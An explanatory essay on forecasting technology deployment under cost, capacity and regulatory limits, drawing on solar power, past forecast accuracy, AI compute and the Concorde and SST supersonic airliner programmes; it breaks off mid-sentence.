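# Forecasting the deployment of transformative technologies under cost, capacity and regulatory limits

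## What a deployment forecast predicts and what limits it

A deployment forecast is a prediction of how much of a technology will be in use, in what version, by whom and by when. It is a form of technology forecasting, which became a discipline after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter militarily. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines the practice broadly, as predicting the "invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance, or rate of diffusion" of something useful. This definition covers both predicting the year of the first working prototype and predicting how many households will own the product twenty years later. A forecast of household ownership can still be badly wrong even if it relies on a correct date for the prototype.

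The prediction that ordinary households will have robot housekeepers by 2040 combines four questions: whether anyone can build such a robot, whether makers can sell it at a price households will pay, whether factories can produce enough of them, and whether the law will allow them into homes. A working robot in a laboratory shows only that one can be built.

*A Framework for State-Level Renewable Energy Market Potential Studies* (Kreycik, Vimmerstedt and Doris, 2010) describes four estimates of renewable energy potential, each smaller than the one before. Resource potential is all the wind or sunlight in a region. Technical potential is the part that working equipment could capture on usable land. NREL's *Estimating Renewable Energy Economic Potential in the United States* defines economic potential as the part of technical potential that costs less to generate than the revenue available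 for it. Market potential also accounts for demand, supply, regulation, incentives and the behaviour of investors and consumers. Market potential is still hypothetical, and Kreycik and colleagues warn against reading it as a projection of future supply.

Their last step combines things that a deployment forecaster needs to keep separate because they change at different speeds. A price can fall within months, a factory takes years to build, and a legislature can lift a ban in an afternoon or leave it in place for decades. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *AI Exposure and AI Resilience*, come closer to the four questions in a framework for judging how AI threatens software companies. They count an AI capability as economically relevant only when a company can use it with "sufficient reliability, availability, viability, and permissibility". Separating the questions does not by itself produce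 a forecast. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, nobody yet has a model with validated parameters that links AI capabilities to changes in society.

### Versions, limits and a schematic

A technology can take different forms, or versions, which vary in quality, price, resources used per user or permitted uses. People often argue about a technology's arrival while picturing different versions of it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), for example, is roughly AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) distinguishes "expensive superhuman AGI" and "cheap but uneven AGI" from AI that does nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Someone who predicts "AGI by 2043" could be right about either of the first two versions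 but wrong about the one that would remake the economy.

Cost, capacity and regulation limit the use of any working version of a technology. The cost limit depends on what buyers will pay compared with what supply costs. The capacity limit is how much producers can physically make, power or serve at a given time. The regulatory limit is set by laws, permits and official conditions. A limit is currently binding if relaxing it alone would raise use.

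As a schematic, and no more than that:

> use at time *t* ≤ the smallest of *D*(*p*, *t*), *K*(*t*) and *L*(*t*)

Here *D* is the number of users who want the version at the going price *p*, *K* is the number that producers can supply, and *L* is the number that the law permits. The formula gives only an upper limit because use can stay below all three numbers while people hear about a product, learn to use it and rearrange their work around it.

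To illustrate the schematic, we can imagine a company that leases out a machine for home kidney dialysis. The figures are in thousands of patients.

| Year | Demand at the going price | Supply capacity | Permitted number | Most possible use | Binding limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 100 | 60 | 40 | Cost |
| 2 | 250 | 120 | 300 | 120 | Capacity |
| 3 | 400 | 500 | 300 | 300 | Regulation |
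| 4 | 450 | 700 | no cap | 450 | Cost |

In year 1 the lease is so expensive that a second factory would add no patients. In year 2 the company cuts the price and the regulator replaces a small trial licence with a larger quota, but the factory cannot meet demand. A new factory opens in year 3, and the quota then limits the number of patients. The regulator removes the quota in year 4, and price is again the limit.

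A forecaster in year 1 who correctly saw that price was the only thing limiting deployment, and who also predicted the price cut, would naturally have forecast 250,000 patients for year 2, more than twice the real maximum. The table also shows the gain from relaxing a limit, which depends on the next-lowest limit. In year 2, extra capacity could have added at most 130,000 patients before cost became the limit. Dropping the quota a year early, in year 3, would have added 100,000.

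### Where the schematic misleads

The table's columns affect one another, although it treats them as independent numbers. Regulation can reduce demand without setting a quota. For example, a rule that a nurse must attend every dialysis session would leave the permitted number unchanged but raise the price of treatment, which would reduce demand. Home solar power is subject to a milder form of this effect. The National Academies' *Electricity from Renewable Resources* (2010) notes that installers bear costs for permits and for contracts to connect each house to the grid. A forecaster who looked only for legal caps on the number of solar roofs would miss the effect of these costs on demand.

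A more serious problem for the schematic is that scarcity also raises price. If the dialysis company holds its price in year 2, 130,000 patients wait. If it raises the price until only 120,000 still want the machine, demand at that price equals capacity, and the table's two columns show the same number. A reader would then be inclined to blame the price, even though capacity is the underlying limit. Comparing the price with the cost of production helps identify such cases. A price far above that cost usually indicates a shortage or a seller with little competition. In a shortage, cheaper production would do little to increase use until someone builds more capacity.

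The solar industry ran into a supply limit in the 2000s. Most panels contain polysilicon, a purified form of silicon, and subsidies in countries such as Germany and Spain raised demand for panels faster than silicon plants could expand. MIT Technology Review's *Solar Costs Heading Down* (2008) reports that the spot price of solar silicon rose from $24 a kilogram in 2003 to $400 in 2007. Jifan Gao, who ran the panel maker Trina Solar, told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, that supplies at one point met only 20% to 30% of manufacturers' demand. The shortage meant high prices for panel buyers, though the spot figures exaggerate what they faced because panel makers bought most of their silicon on contract.

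High prices also pay for new capacity. According to Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Market Analysis*, the 2008 price peak set off so much construction that the usual interval between a trough and a peak in prices halved from eight years to four. In figures collected by Sun & Wind Energy (2012), the spot price had fallen to $125 by March 2009 and $28 by March 2012. New plants were only part of the reason, because the financial crisis also cut demand in this period. The binding limit moved from supply to the buyers' ability to pay. Knowledge at Wharton found that within about a year, manufacturers' main worry had shifted from silicon to tight credit.

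A forecaster who held the capacity column at its 2007 level would have been badly wrong, and many in the industry did something close to that. In *The thin-film PV equipment market*, John West of the market research firm VLSI Research recalled that persistently high silicon prices had seemed inevitable in 2008. Everyone knew prices would fall eventually, he wrote, but no one predicted how fast or how far. Silicon is one commodity and the decade was unusual, so the speed of the collapse is no guide to other shortages. The mechanism, however, applies more generally. Suppliers who get rich from a shortage have the means and the motive to end it, unless something else stands in the way, such as a permit, a rare material or a long construction time.

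### How limits choose among versions

Limits affect which version of a technology people end up with, as well as how much of it is deployed. During the silicon shortage, some manufacturers sold thin-film solar panels, which need little or no silicon, and the National Academies credit the shortage with spurring their growth. Thin film had nearly 20% of the world market in 2009, but its share fell below 10% once silicon became cheap, according to Recharge's *How thin-film can seize the opportunity to stage a comeback*.

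If producers have an amount *R* of some scarce input, and version *v* needs *r* of it per user, they can serve *R*/*r* users with that version. Suppose the dialysis machine needs 10 filters per patient each month and the filter plants make 1.2 million a month. That is enough for 120,000 patients, the capacity in year 2. A slower machine that needs only 4 filters per patient could serve 300,000. If only 200,000 patients would accept the slower machine, it would still reach 80,000 more than the original could.

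Whether the company offers the slower machine depends on profit per filter. If the company makes a monthly profit of $1,000 per patient on the original machine and $600 on the slower one, it earns $100 per filter from the first and $150 from the second, so it favours the slower one. If enough rich patients would each yield $2,000 a month on the original, that machine earns more per filter. When an input is scarce, companies therefore tend to favour the version that uses the least of it per user, unless enough buyers will pay a large premium for the version that uses more.

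Conditional permits similarly favor some versions of a technology over others by restricting how it can be used. If a regulator licenses a machine only for particular patients under particular supervision, makers that designed for those patients have an advantage. The maker of an all-purpose machine must either prove it safe in every use or sell it for only some of the uses it is capable of. Supersonic airliners were restricted in this second way, since many governments barred them from flying at supersonic speed over land. Mandl and colleagues observe that AI requirements such as traceability and human oversight are especially relevant where decisions concern people or protected information. A program that drafts letters for a clerk to sign should therefore meet such requirements sooner than one that decides benefit claims by itself, even if both use the same model.

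### Terms for AI

Developers train an AI model by feeding it very large amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. Inference means running the trained model to produce answers, which happens every time someone uses the system. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "compute" to mean the computing resources both activities need, including specialised chips and the software and infrastructure around them. Although training largely determines what a model can do, the number of people it can serve depends on the compute left over for inference. The capacity limit on use therefore applies mostly to inference, as AI companies found when computing capacity ran short in 2026.

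Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word and are the usual unit of price. Tokens also help explain why the technology comes in so many versions. Bengio and colleagues describe "reasoning systems", which write out intermediate steps before answering and need more compute per use. They also describe distillation, in which developers train a student model on the outputs of a stronger and usually larger one. A company can therefore sell both slow, expensive answers and quick, cheap ones, so forecasters of "AI use" have to specify which kind they mean.

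Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the research group Epoch AI explains that it divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion such operations per second. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These are theoretical peak figures, so two fleets of equal size by this measure may produce tokens at quite different rates.

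Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). About half of its compute that year went to research and training, and the other half to inference. With around a billion users, that is very roughly one H100-equivalent of inference per thousand users, most of whom are presumably not using it at any given moment.

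For forecasting deployment, the most useful definition of transformative AI is AI that can do most economically valuable work at about human cost or less, but authors use different thresholds. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, first defines it by its effect, a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and then gives a more detailed definition with several alternative criteria. One is that AI can do, unaided, the tasks that account for most full-time jobs or over half of world wages, for about what it would cost to employ people. Another is that AI can do everything human scientists do in developing a world-changing technology, with no condition on price.

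Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set a stricter standard, counting AI as transformative only if it does work equal to a person's for at most $25 an hour and is already deployed at scale. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) requires AI that performs every economically valuable task better than humans, but does not say whether it must be in use. Two forecasters who agree on every detail of technical progress could therefore give dates for "transformative AI" that are years apart, because one is predicting when AI will have an ability and the other when that ability will spread through the economy.

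To forecast deployment, a forecaster first looks at how earlier forecasts fared and how fast comparable technologies spread. These past cases form a reference class, which provides a starting estimate. The forecaster then chooses which version of the technology to forecast, because cost, capacity and law all depend on the version. The next step is to estimate what that version will cost, how many people will buy it at that cost, how many users producers could supply by the date in question, and what laws and permits will allow. The forecaster combines these estimates, allowing for how they affect one another, then checks the result against what people can already buy and use. After this check, the forecaster often has to return to an earlier step.

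## How accurate past technology forecasts were

The quickest way to get a starting estimate is to find similar past forecasts and count how many came true. Counting requires no assumptions about prices, factories or law, so a forecaster can do it before modelling any limits. Researchers who scored old forecasts report hit rates from about 20% to about 80%. Much of that spread comes from which technologies they looked at and how strictly they judged whether forecasts came true on time.

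### Growth markets and inventions

The low figure comes from Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor at Baruch College. *Growth market forecasting revisited* (Schnaars and Berenson, 1986) reviewed forecasts from the 1960s and 1970s that a product would soon have a large market. Fewer than one in four came true, according to Influencer Relations' *No Alternative To Megamistakes?*.

Schnaars then wrote a book on the subject, *Megamistakes* (1989). It draws on dozens of studies, including a 1966 exercise by the engineering company TRW, corporate planning reports and articles in Business Week and the Wall Street Journal. The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts* gives the forecasts' hit rate as about 20%. A forecast counted as correct only if the predicted market materialised, so it failed if the product worked and went on sale but found few buyers. This makes the record more useful for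 deployment forecasting than one that only covers whether products were built.

Schnaars blamed the misses on forecasters' enthusiasm for the technology. They had seldom asked who would buy the product, how many buyers there were, or whether it was enough of an improvement on what those buyers already had to justify the price. In 1972, for example, forecasters expected Goodyear's moving pavements to be a $6 billion business in the 1980s. Forecasters made the same mistake with AT&T's Picturephone, an early videophone. In the schematic's terms, these forecasters knew that a working version existed and assumed there would be demand at the going price. They also didn't correct one another. Woudhuysen (1989), reviewing the book in *Back to the future again*, singles out its chapter on the mood of the 1960s, when expert opinion was nearly unanimous.

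The best-known list of technology forecasts is in *The Year 2000* (1967), where Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute named 100 technical innovations "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts independently rate each item. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, the scale ran from 1 ("Bingo", a remarkable prediction that had materialised) through 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What?"), and an item counted as accurate if its average was 2 or lower. About 45% of the items met that standard. The pervasive use of computers in business was among the best-rated items and human hibernation among the worst.

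Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those about computers and communication were correct, while no other field exceeded 50%. The overall average was 45%, so the other eight fields together must have scored lower. The economist John Kay, looking back at the same forecasts, thought electronics was the only area where extending past trends would have underestimated the pace of change. He also noted that some forecasts failed for reasons unrelated to engineering. Automated grocery stores, for example, were feasible, but people did not want them.

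Kahn and Wiener were much more confident than this record warrants. They put their own agreement with the estimates on the list at 90% to 95%, a figure that could mean several things. Muehlhauser checked their confidence against a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which the pair would have bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities from 17% to 83%, so the pair's probability for each of the 100 "very likely" items should have been above 83%. For comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of their answers to general knowledge questions tend to be right 70% to 80% of the time.

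Older predictions were about as accurate on average. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of the predictions Americans made in that period had come true or were coming true. The textbook chapter *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* reports that the share ranged from 18% for housing to 78% for new materials, with a median of 45% across technologies. Predictions about materials did much worse in Albright's scoring, at 50% or less, so a field's accuracy in one period is weak evidence of its accuracy in the next.

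Wise also found that specialists predicted no better in their own subject than anyone else. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This lower accuracy is a concern for deployment forecasters because who uses a product, and for what, is closer to an effect than to an invention.

### Energy demand and solar power

Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, checked forecasts of US energy use in 2000, including dozens that the Department of Energy had reviewed in 1979. Almost all were too high, even though a country's energy use seems easier to forecast than a list of inventions because it is a large total that changes slowly. The last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo was 201 exajoules, and the country used 103.

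That forecast assumed that energy use would keep growing in step with the economy, at 3.6% a year, but it actually grew at a little over 1%. After the embargo, people and firms found ways to use less energy, so energy use no longer kept pace with output. Wrong guesses about price explain only part of the error. A 1979 forecast by the economists Hudson and Jorgenson had oil and electricity prices for 2000 about right but still overestimated energy use by more than 60%. Craig and colleagues cite later work showing that such models give the right consumption only with prices several times higher than the real ones. The models could not represent technology improving in response to economic conditions.

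The energy analyst Chauncey Starr extrapolated the share of US energy used to generate electricity, which had been growing by 2.6% a year. This trend implied a share of 50% in 2000, but the actual share was 33%. If the trend had continued, the share would have passed 100% around 2027. The California Energy Commission avoided this kind of mistake in the 1970s by considering how many households had yet to buy an air conditioner. Nearly every household in the Sacramento valley already had one, so the commission correctly reasoned that growth in electricity demand would slow.

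A forecast can also be right by luck. A 1963 study by the research institute Resources for the Future was about right for 1980 because it assumed too little growth before the embargo and too much after it. Its figure for 2000 was 37% too high. Amory Lovins's 1976 scenario, meant to show that a low-energy future was feasible, came very close to total energy use in 2000. But it had 26% of that energy coming from renewables and none from nuclear power, when the actual shares were 7% and about 8%.

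Forecasts of solar power erred in the other direction, and by more. In 2010 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, expected the world to have 294 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2030. The world passed that level more than a decade early, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power*. In early 2016 the agency projected additions of 50 gigawatts a year, ScienceAlert reported. In the agency's 2018 baseline, yearly additions declined to 90 gigawatts by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). Actual additions in 2024 were around 540 gigawatts, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. The agency expected nearly 600 gigawatts for 2025, pv magazine reported in *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025).

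Commercial forecasts were also too low. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly solar installations to peak at 120 to 125 gigawatts through 2024, but the industry passed that level in 2020, according to PV Tech.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Outcome divided by forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US energy use in 2000: official, 1972 | 201 EJ | 103 EJ | 0.5 |
| The same, revised in 1975 | 172 EJ | 103 EJ | 0.6 |
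| The same: Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | 168 EJ | 103 EJ | 0.6 |
| The same: Resources for the Future, 1963 | 141 EJ | 103 EJ | 0.7 |
| Solar capacity added in 2024: IEA, early 2016 | 50 GW | about 540 GW | about 11 |
| The same: Wood Mackenzie, 2019 | at most 125 GW | about 540 GW | more than 4 |

The two groups are not directly comparable, because yearly sales of a young product can grow tenfold in a decade, far faster than a rich country's total energy use can grow.

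In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Jonathan Koomey, who co-wrote the 2002 review, compared the IEA's scenarios to look for the cause of the solar error. Moving from the weakest assumed policies to the strongest roughly tripled or quadrupled yearly installations in 2040. Koomey inferred that the agency treated government support as the main and perhaps the only force behind solar, so yearly sales stopped growing whenever support stayed level. Koomey also suspected a built-in cap on how much variable power the grid could absorb. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) notes that academic and industry forecasts also generally showed solar growth slowing because of intermittency and storage.

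These assumptions gave too little weight to falling costs. Each doubling of the number of panels ever made had cut their unit cost by 20% to 25%, a pattern called an experience curve. The IEA's flat forecast of annual installations therefore implied much cheaper panels. The world had roughly 500 gigawatts installed at the end of 2018, so adding 100 a year for twenty years would multiply the total by five. That is a little over two doublings, enough to cut costs by 40% to 50%, and buyers would probably want more panels each year at those prices. Other energy models had the same weakness. According to a summary of *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, projections from the 2010s had solar costs falling by 2.6% a year, but they actually fell by around 15% a year. Over ten years, those rates would reduce costs by 23% and 80% respectively.

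The IEA attributes the error to governments repeatedly changing their policies. Its *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* notes that China raised its 2020 solar target from 1.8 gigawatts in 2008 to 105 gigawatts in 2016. According to Carbon Brief's *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030*, the agency also stresses that none of its long-range scenarios "should be regarded as a forecast". Both points have some force, though the second does not excuse Wood Mackenzie. But cheaper panels make a higher target cheaper to meet, and the IEA itself credits China's success to a "virtuous cycle" of policy support and falling costs. A scenario that holds policy fixed while costs fall omits the effect of those falling costs on policy. Treating the schematic's columns as independent causes this omission, which here produced a tenfold error.

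Policy can still be the binding limit. In October 2025 the IEA cut its forecast for growth in all renewable capacity by 2030 from 5,500 to 4,600 gigawatts, RTÉ reported, mainly because the United States was ending tax incentives early and China was replacing fixed tariffs with competitive auctions. A forecaster who simply doubled the IEA's figures because it had underestimated solar could not account for such policy changes.

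### Problems with the scores

None of this shows that technology forecasts in general run too high or too low. Schnaars and Berenson collected only predictions of growth, so their sample excluded any product that was expected to stay small but then took off, and nearly every mistake they could find was a forecast that was too high. The solar cases have the opposite bias, because critics went back to the IEA's projections after solar had boomed. Wise's sample included both predictions of change and predictions of no change, and neither kind was more accurate than the other.

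The forecasts also provide less evidence than their number suggests. *The Year 2000* is one of Schnaars's sources, so the two records overlap. Nearly all the energy forecasts of the 1970s missed the same change in how Americans used energy, and the IEA repeated much the same solar projection year after year, so each of these two groups is closer to one mistake than to dozens of separate ones.

Vague wording also makes forecasts hard to score. Wise used only predictions that were clear enough to judge. Albright's panel scored all 100 and often disagreed, such as on "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Averaging the marks can hide these disagreements. If four judges answer "Bingo" and four answer "Not Yet", the average is exactly 2, and the item passes even though half the panel thinks it has not happened. Predictions also get credit for being remarkable, which is hard to judge decades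 later. Muehlhauser points out that nobody polled experts in 1967 on the same 100 items, so there is no baseline for how surprising the successes were.

Forecasters who grade their own work tend to report higher accuracy. The futurist Andy Hines estimated that he and his colleagues were right about 67% of the time, and found the results from Albright's panel sobering. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed 86%. According to figures quoted by Dan Luu, Kurzweil's supporters counted 115 of 147 predictions (78%) as correct, and they reach 86% only by adding another 12 to that count.

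The scorers also disagreed about forecasts that were right but late. "Not Yet" counts against a prediction on Albright's scale, whereas Wise counted predictions "in the process of fulfilment" as successes, so their similar averages measure slightly different things. Woudhuysen objected in 1989 that many of the ideas Schnaars dismissed might still have a future, including teleshopping and computer-guided cars, both of which have since come into use.

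A deployment forecast includes a date, so it is wrong if the technology arrives late. A company that builds a factory twenty years before its customers appear will probably fail before then, but for someone who wants to know whether the technology will ever matter, the same forecast was nearly right. Recording how late each technology arrived is therefore more useful than only marking its forecast right or wrong. If, say, 20% of a class of forecasts came true on time and another 40% within the following twenty years, forecasters would have reason to predict later dates, but much less reason to doubt that the products would ever sell.

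### Which of Schnaars's lessons still apply

Several products on Schnaars's list of failures came into wide use within 25 years of the book's publication. Picture phones and computer-telephones became features of the smartphone, and the web replaced videotex, an early service for reading pages of information on a home screen. The forecasters were right about the general idea but wrong about the timing, for two reasons that still apply. They expected prices to fall faster than they did, and they overestimated what people would pay, so buyers held back even when prices reached the predicted level. They also failed to predict the form the products would take. For example, people got video calls as a small addition to devices they had bought for other purposes.

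Schnaars did say that computers were an exception because even boastful forecasts about them had come true, but spent little of the book on this. In many markets the exception now matters more than the general pattern, because a technology that keeps improving exponentially ends up inside other products. In *Predicting the market evolution of computers*, Schnaars and Carvalho (2004) found that expectations rose sharply after 1950 and proved right only because sales rose just as sharply. Computer forecasters therefore do not seem to have been more careful than those who made failed predictions about technologies such as moving pavements.

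The likelier explanation is that chips have many uses, so a wide range of companies gained from making them better and helped pay for it. Much of the improvement was also invisible to consumers and didn't require them to change their habits. The Picturephone, by contrast, depended on whether one company's customers wanted it. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it covers only progress in computing itself. It doesn't help predict whether people will want a particular product built on cheap computing, which is the kind of question that Schnaars's forecasters got wrong.

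Schnaars urged companies to start small, try many things and stay flexible. Internet companies now do this routinely, releasing a trial version, watching how people use it and then expanding or cancelling it. The book's closing advice, to assume that the future will be similar to the present, is less reliable. Google's email service relied both on storage becoming very cheap and on people continuing to use email much as before. Forecasters can likewise assume change where a measured trend supports it and stable habits elsewhere. But the energy forecasts show that habits can also shift when prices or policy give people a strong enough reason.

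### Choosing a reference class

Because these hit rates differ so much, a forecaster can reach almost any starting estimate by choosing a suitable comparison. The National Research Council describes a procedure by Green and Armstrong that makes this harder. An organiser defines the new case precisely and, where possible, lists its possible outcomes. At least five experts then name as many comparable past cases as they can, without yet judging how similar they are. Next, the experts rate each case for similarity and match its outcome to one on the list. The organiser turns their answers into a forecast using a rule fixed in advance, such as adopting the outcome of the case rated most similar.

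A deployment forecast is best compared with past forecasts that made the same kind of claim and faced similar limits on use. A prediction that a product will find a mass market belongs with Schnaars's growth markets, even if the product contains a computer, while a prediction that computing will get cheaper belongs with the computing forecasts. A forecast about an AI product usually involves both claims, so it is better to split it than to average the two groups' figures of 20% and 80%. The time horizon has to match as well. *The Accuracy of Business Week's Industry Outlook Survey* found that 80% of the magazine's outlooks had an industry's general direction right for the coming year, which is far easier than predicting the size of a new market twenty years ahead.

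How far to move from the starting estimate depends on how much more likely the new evidence is if the forecast comes true than if it fails. Suppose the maker of the dialysis machine predicts 450,000 patients by year 4, and the starting estimate is a hit rate of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Clinics are already reordering the machine at full price. If early reorders like these occur in 60% of cases where such a forecast comes true and 15% of cases where it fails, they are four times as likely when the forecast comes true. The odds become 4 to 4, or 50%. If the starting estimate were 80%, the same evidence would raise it to 94%.

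Nobody has measured those two percentages for the historical samples, so they are judgements. Writing them down still helps, because it makes the forecaster ask how many failures had the same promising feature. A working prototype should move the estimate very little, since failures such as the Picturephone had one too. Evidence also tends to overlap. Rising orders, a new factory and an optimistic investor may all reflect the same early sales, so multiplying the odds for each would count those sales three times.

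A forecast of an amount needs a range as well as a probability, and the errors of past forecasts can show how wide that range should be. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) does this for costs, using a formula for forecast errors that worked well on many technologies. Its range for solar panels is fairly wide because their price had strayed far from its trend in the early 2000s. The number of users is probably harder to predict than cost, since it depends on capacity and regulation as well as cost. A forecaster who ends up far from the starting estimate should be able to identify a particular limit that is looser or tighter than in the comparison cases, and have some evidence that it will stay that way until the forecast date.

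## Choosing which version to forecast, with airliners as the example

A starting estimate from past forecasts is useful only once the forecaster has decided which version of the technology it applies to. In the 1960s, governments and the aircraft industry widely expected flying to become faster and roomier as more people did it. Air travel did become a mass market, but most passengers now sit close together in aircraft that are no faster than the jets of 1970. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* (1980), a study for the US Congress, lists the 1970 Boeing 747 at 575 miles an hour, which is still a normal cruising speed. In 1966, a forecast of huge growth in air travel could easily have sounded the same as a forecast that this growth would happen in supersonic aircraft, but only the first was right.

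### The supersonic forecast

A supersonic aircraft flies faster than sound, or above Mach 1, and people on the ground hear its shock wave as a boom. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build a Mach 2 airliner, Concorde. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced an American rival, the SST, with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in charge.

The FAA also commissioned studies of how many SSTs airlines would buy. *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft*, citing a 1974 article by L. D. Clark in *Minerva*, reports that these studies raised the estimate from between 25 and 125 aircraft to 500, and eventually to more than 800. The figure people still quote is 500, usually with 1990 as the date.

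A forecaster at the time had reasons to distrust the rising numbers. The FAA, which paid for them, was also promoting the aircraft, and its leaders were publicly committed to building it throughout the 1960s. Two other FAA-sponsored studies, by the RAND Corporation in 1962 and the Stanford Research Institute in 1963, had found "no direct economic justification for an SST program". The early designs also failed to meet the agency's own requirements for range and payload.

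The FAA then tested how people would react to the noise. For six months in 1964, military jets flew supersonic over Oklahoma City, typically producing eight booms a day and more than 1,200 in all. In surveys, 27% of residents said they could not accept such booms permanently. A national network of supersonic routes would have exposed tens of millions of people, so a similar share would have meant millions of opponents. The reaction to the tests convinced Boeing, which won the contract to build the SST, that the aircraft would have to stay below the speed of sound over land. That ruled out about a third of the trips counted in the original market estimates.

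In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 203 to end funding, and the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring it. The cost, airport noise and fears for the ozone layer had turned people against the project. By then airlines had reserved 122 of the aircraft, but the government would have recovered its investment only when the 300th was delivered.

### What Concorde cost to run

Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. Sales estimates during its development ranged from 100 to 500 aircraft, but 16 had been built when the production line closed in 1979, and 14 of those entered airline service. The state-owned airlines of Britain and France bought nine for $80 million each, and their governments gave them the rest.

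The argument for speed was that a faster aircraft makes more trips, so each seat carries more passengers. Seats multiplied by cruising speed gives a rough measure of output. The Office of Technology Assessment lists Concorde with 90 seats at 1,300 miles an hour, or 117,000 seat-miles per hour, and the 747 with 405 seats at 575 miles an hour, or about 233,000. One 747 could produce about as many seat-miles per hour as two Concordes, and it cost about half as much as one. If both flew the same number of hours, Concorde needed about four times as much capital per seat-mile. The measure leaves out time on the ground, which reduces a faster aircraft's output by a larger proportion, so if anything it overstates Concorde's output relative to the 747's.

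Concorde also burned roughly as much fuel between New York and London as a 747 with about four times the seats. Fares started at around a fifth more than subsonic first class, and by 2003 a return ticket cost about $12,000.

How many people would pay extra depended on what they thought their time was worth. The Office of Technology Assessment cites a 1978 analysis by A. Dubin that estimated this from two earlier choices, between jets and propeller aircraft around 1960 and between Concorde and ordinary jets in the 1970s. As a rule:

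> a traveller takes the faster flight if the extra fare is less than *k* × hourly income × hours saved

Dubin put *k* at 2.6 for business travellers and 1.3 for everyone else. Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, half the usual time, according to National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026). A business traveller earning $20 an hour would therefore have paid up to $182 extra each way, and a tourist with the same income up to $91. To justify paying an extra $1,000 each way, the business traveller would have needed to earn about $110 an hour, or $220,000 a year, which very few people did in 1978. The estimates of *k* are rough, but they show why a forecast of supersonic passengers needed the distribution of incomes as well as the number of people who wanted a faster trip.

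### Whether cost or the ban stopped supersonic travel

In 1973 the FAA prohibited civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 over the United States. Some people blame this rule for the failure of supersonic travel, and others think the aircraft would have failed anyway.

The ban closed the coast-to-coast market, one of the few large domestic markets with routes long enough to take advantage of the speed. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that a supersonic aircraft would do twice the work of a subsonic one of equal size only on flights longer than about 2,000 nautical miles, slightly less than the distance from New York to Los Angeles. It also thought that an aircraft able to cruise supersonically over land might eventually replace most long-range subsonic jets.

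Losing those routes would also have raised the price of the aircraft, because manufacturers would have spread development costs over fewer sales. In the Office's illustration, better technology cuts supersonic fares by about 10%, which expands the market from 100 aircraft to 175. The longer production run lowers costs further, bringing the total fall in fares to 17%, from 1.5 times the subsonic fare to 1.25 times. A rule that removes customers can have the opposite effect. A ban on speed also discourages quieter designs, because it applies even to aircraft that make no audible boom. The FAA now calls its ban "outdated and unnecessary", although it bases this on advances since 1973.

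The main evidence against blaming the US ban comes from the Atlantic routes. The ban made little difference to flights between London and New York, the best supersonic route in the world, with rich business travellers at both ends. Yet no airline outside Britain and France bought a Concorde. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options in January 1973, about three months before the ban took effect and well before that autumn's oil shock, though they already had good reason to expect a ban. Local opposition to airport noise also hurt sales by keeping Concorde out of New York until late 1977. But *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* reports that after Concorde began flying to New York, its North Atlantic flights averaged about 70% full, and the average for all routes was slightly under 50%.

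The optimists' figures also suggest that the ban explains only part of the shortfall. Taking a third off 500 or 800 aircraft leaves about 330 or 530. Even if lost production runs had halved what was left, airlines would have bought well over a hundred.

Cost was therefore almost certainly the binding limit on Concorde. Repealing the ban would have given it some domestic passengers, but not enough to make up for its fuel bill. The ban may have mattered more for later aircraft, because without it manufacturers would have had a reason to spend the 1980s and 1990s working on a quieter and more efficient successor. It is much harder to judge whether they would have succeeded, because no country offered a large overland market where anyone could have tried.

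### A forecast that included the limits

By 1980 the Office of Technology Assessment could learn from both programmes. It assumed that the overland ban would stay and therefore counted only routes over water. It also distinguished versions of a future supersonic transport, from an improved aluminium Concorde with 200 seats to a titanium aircraft flying at Mach 2.4 with around 300. Its scenarios varied who would build them:

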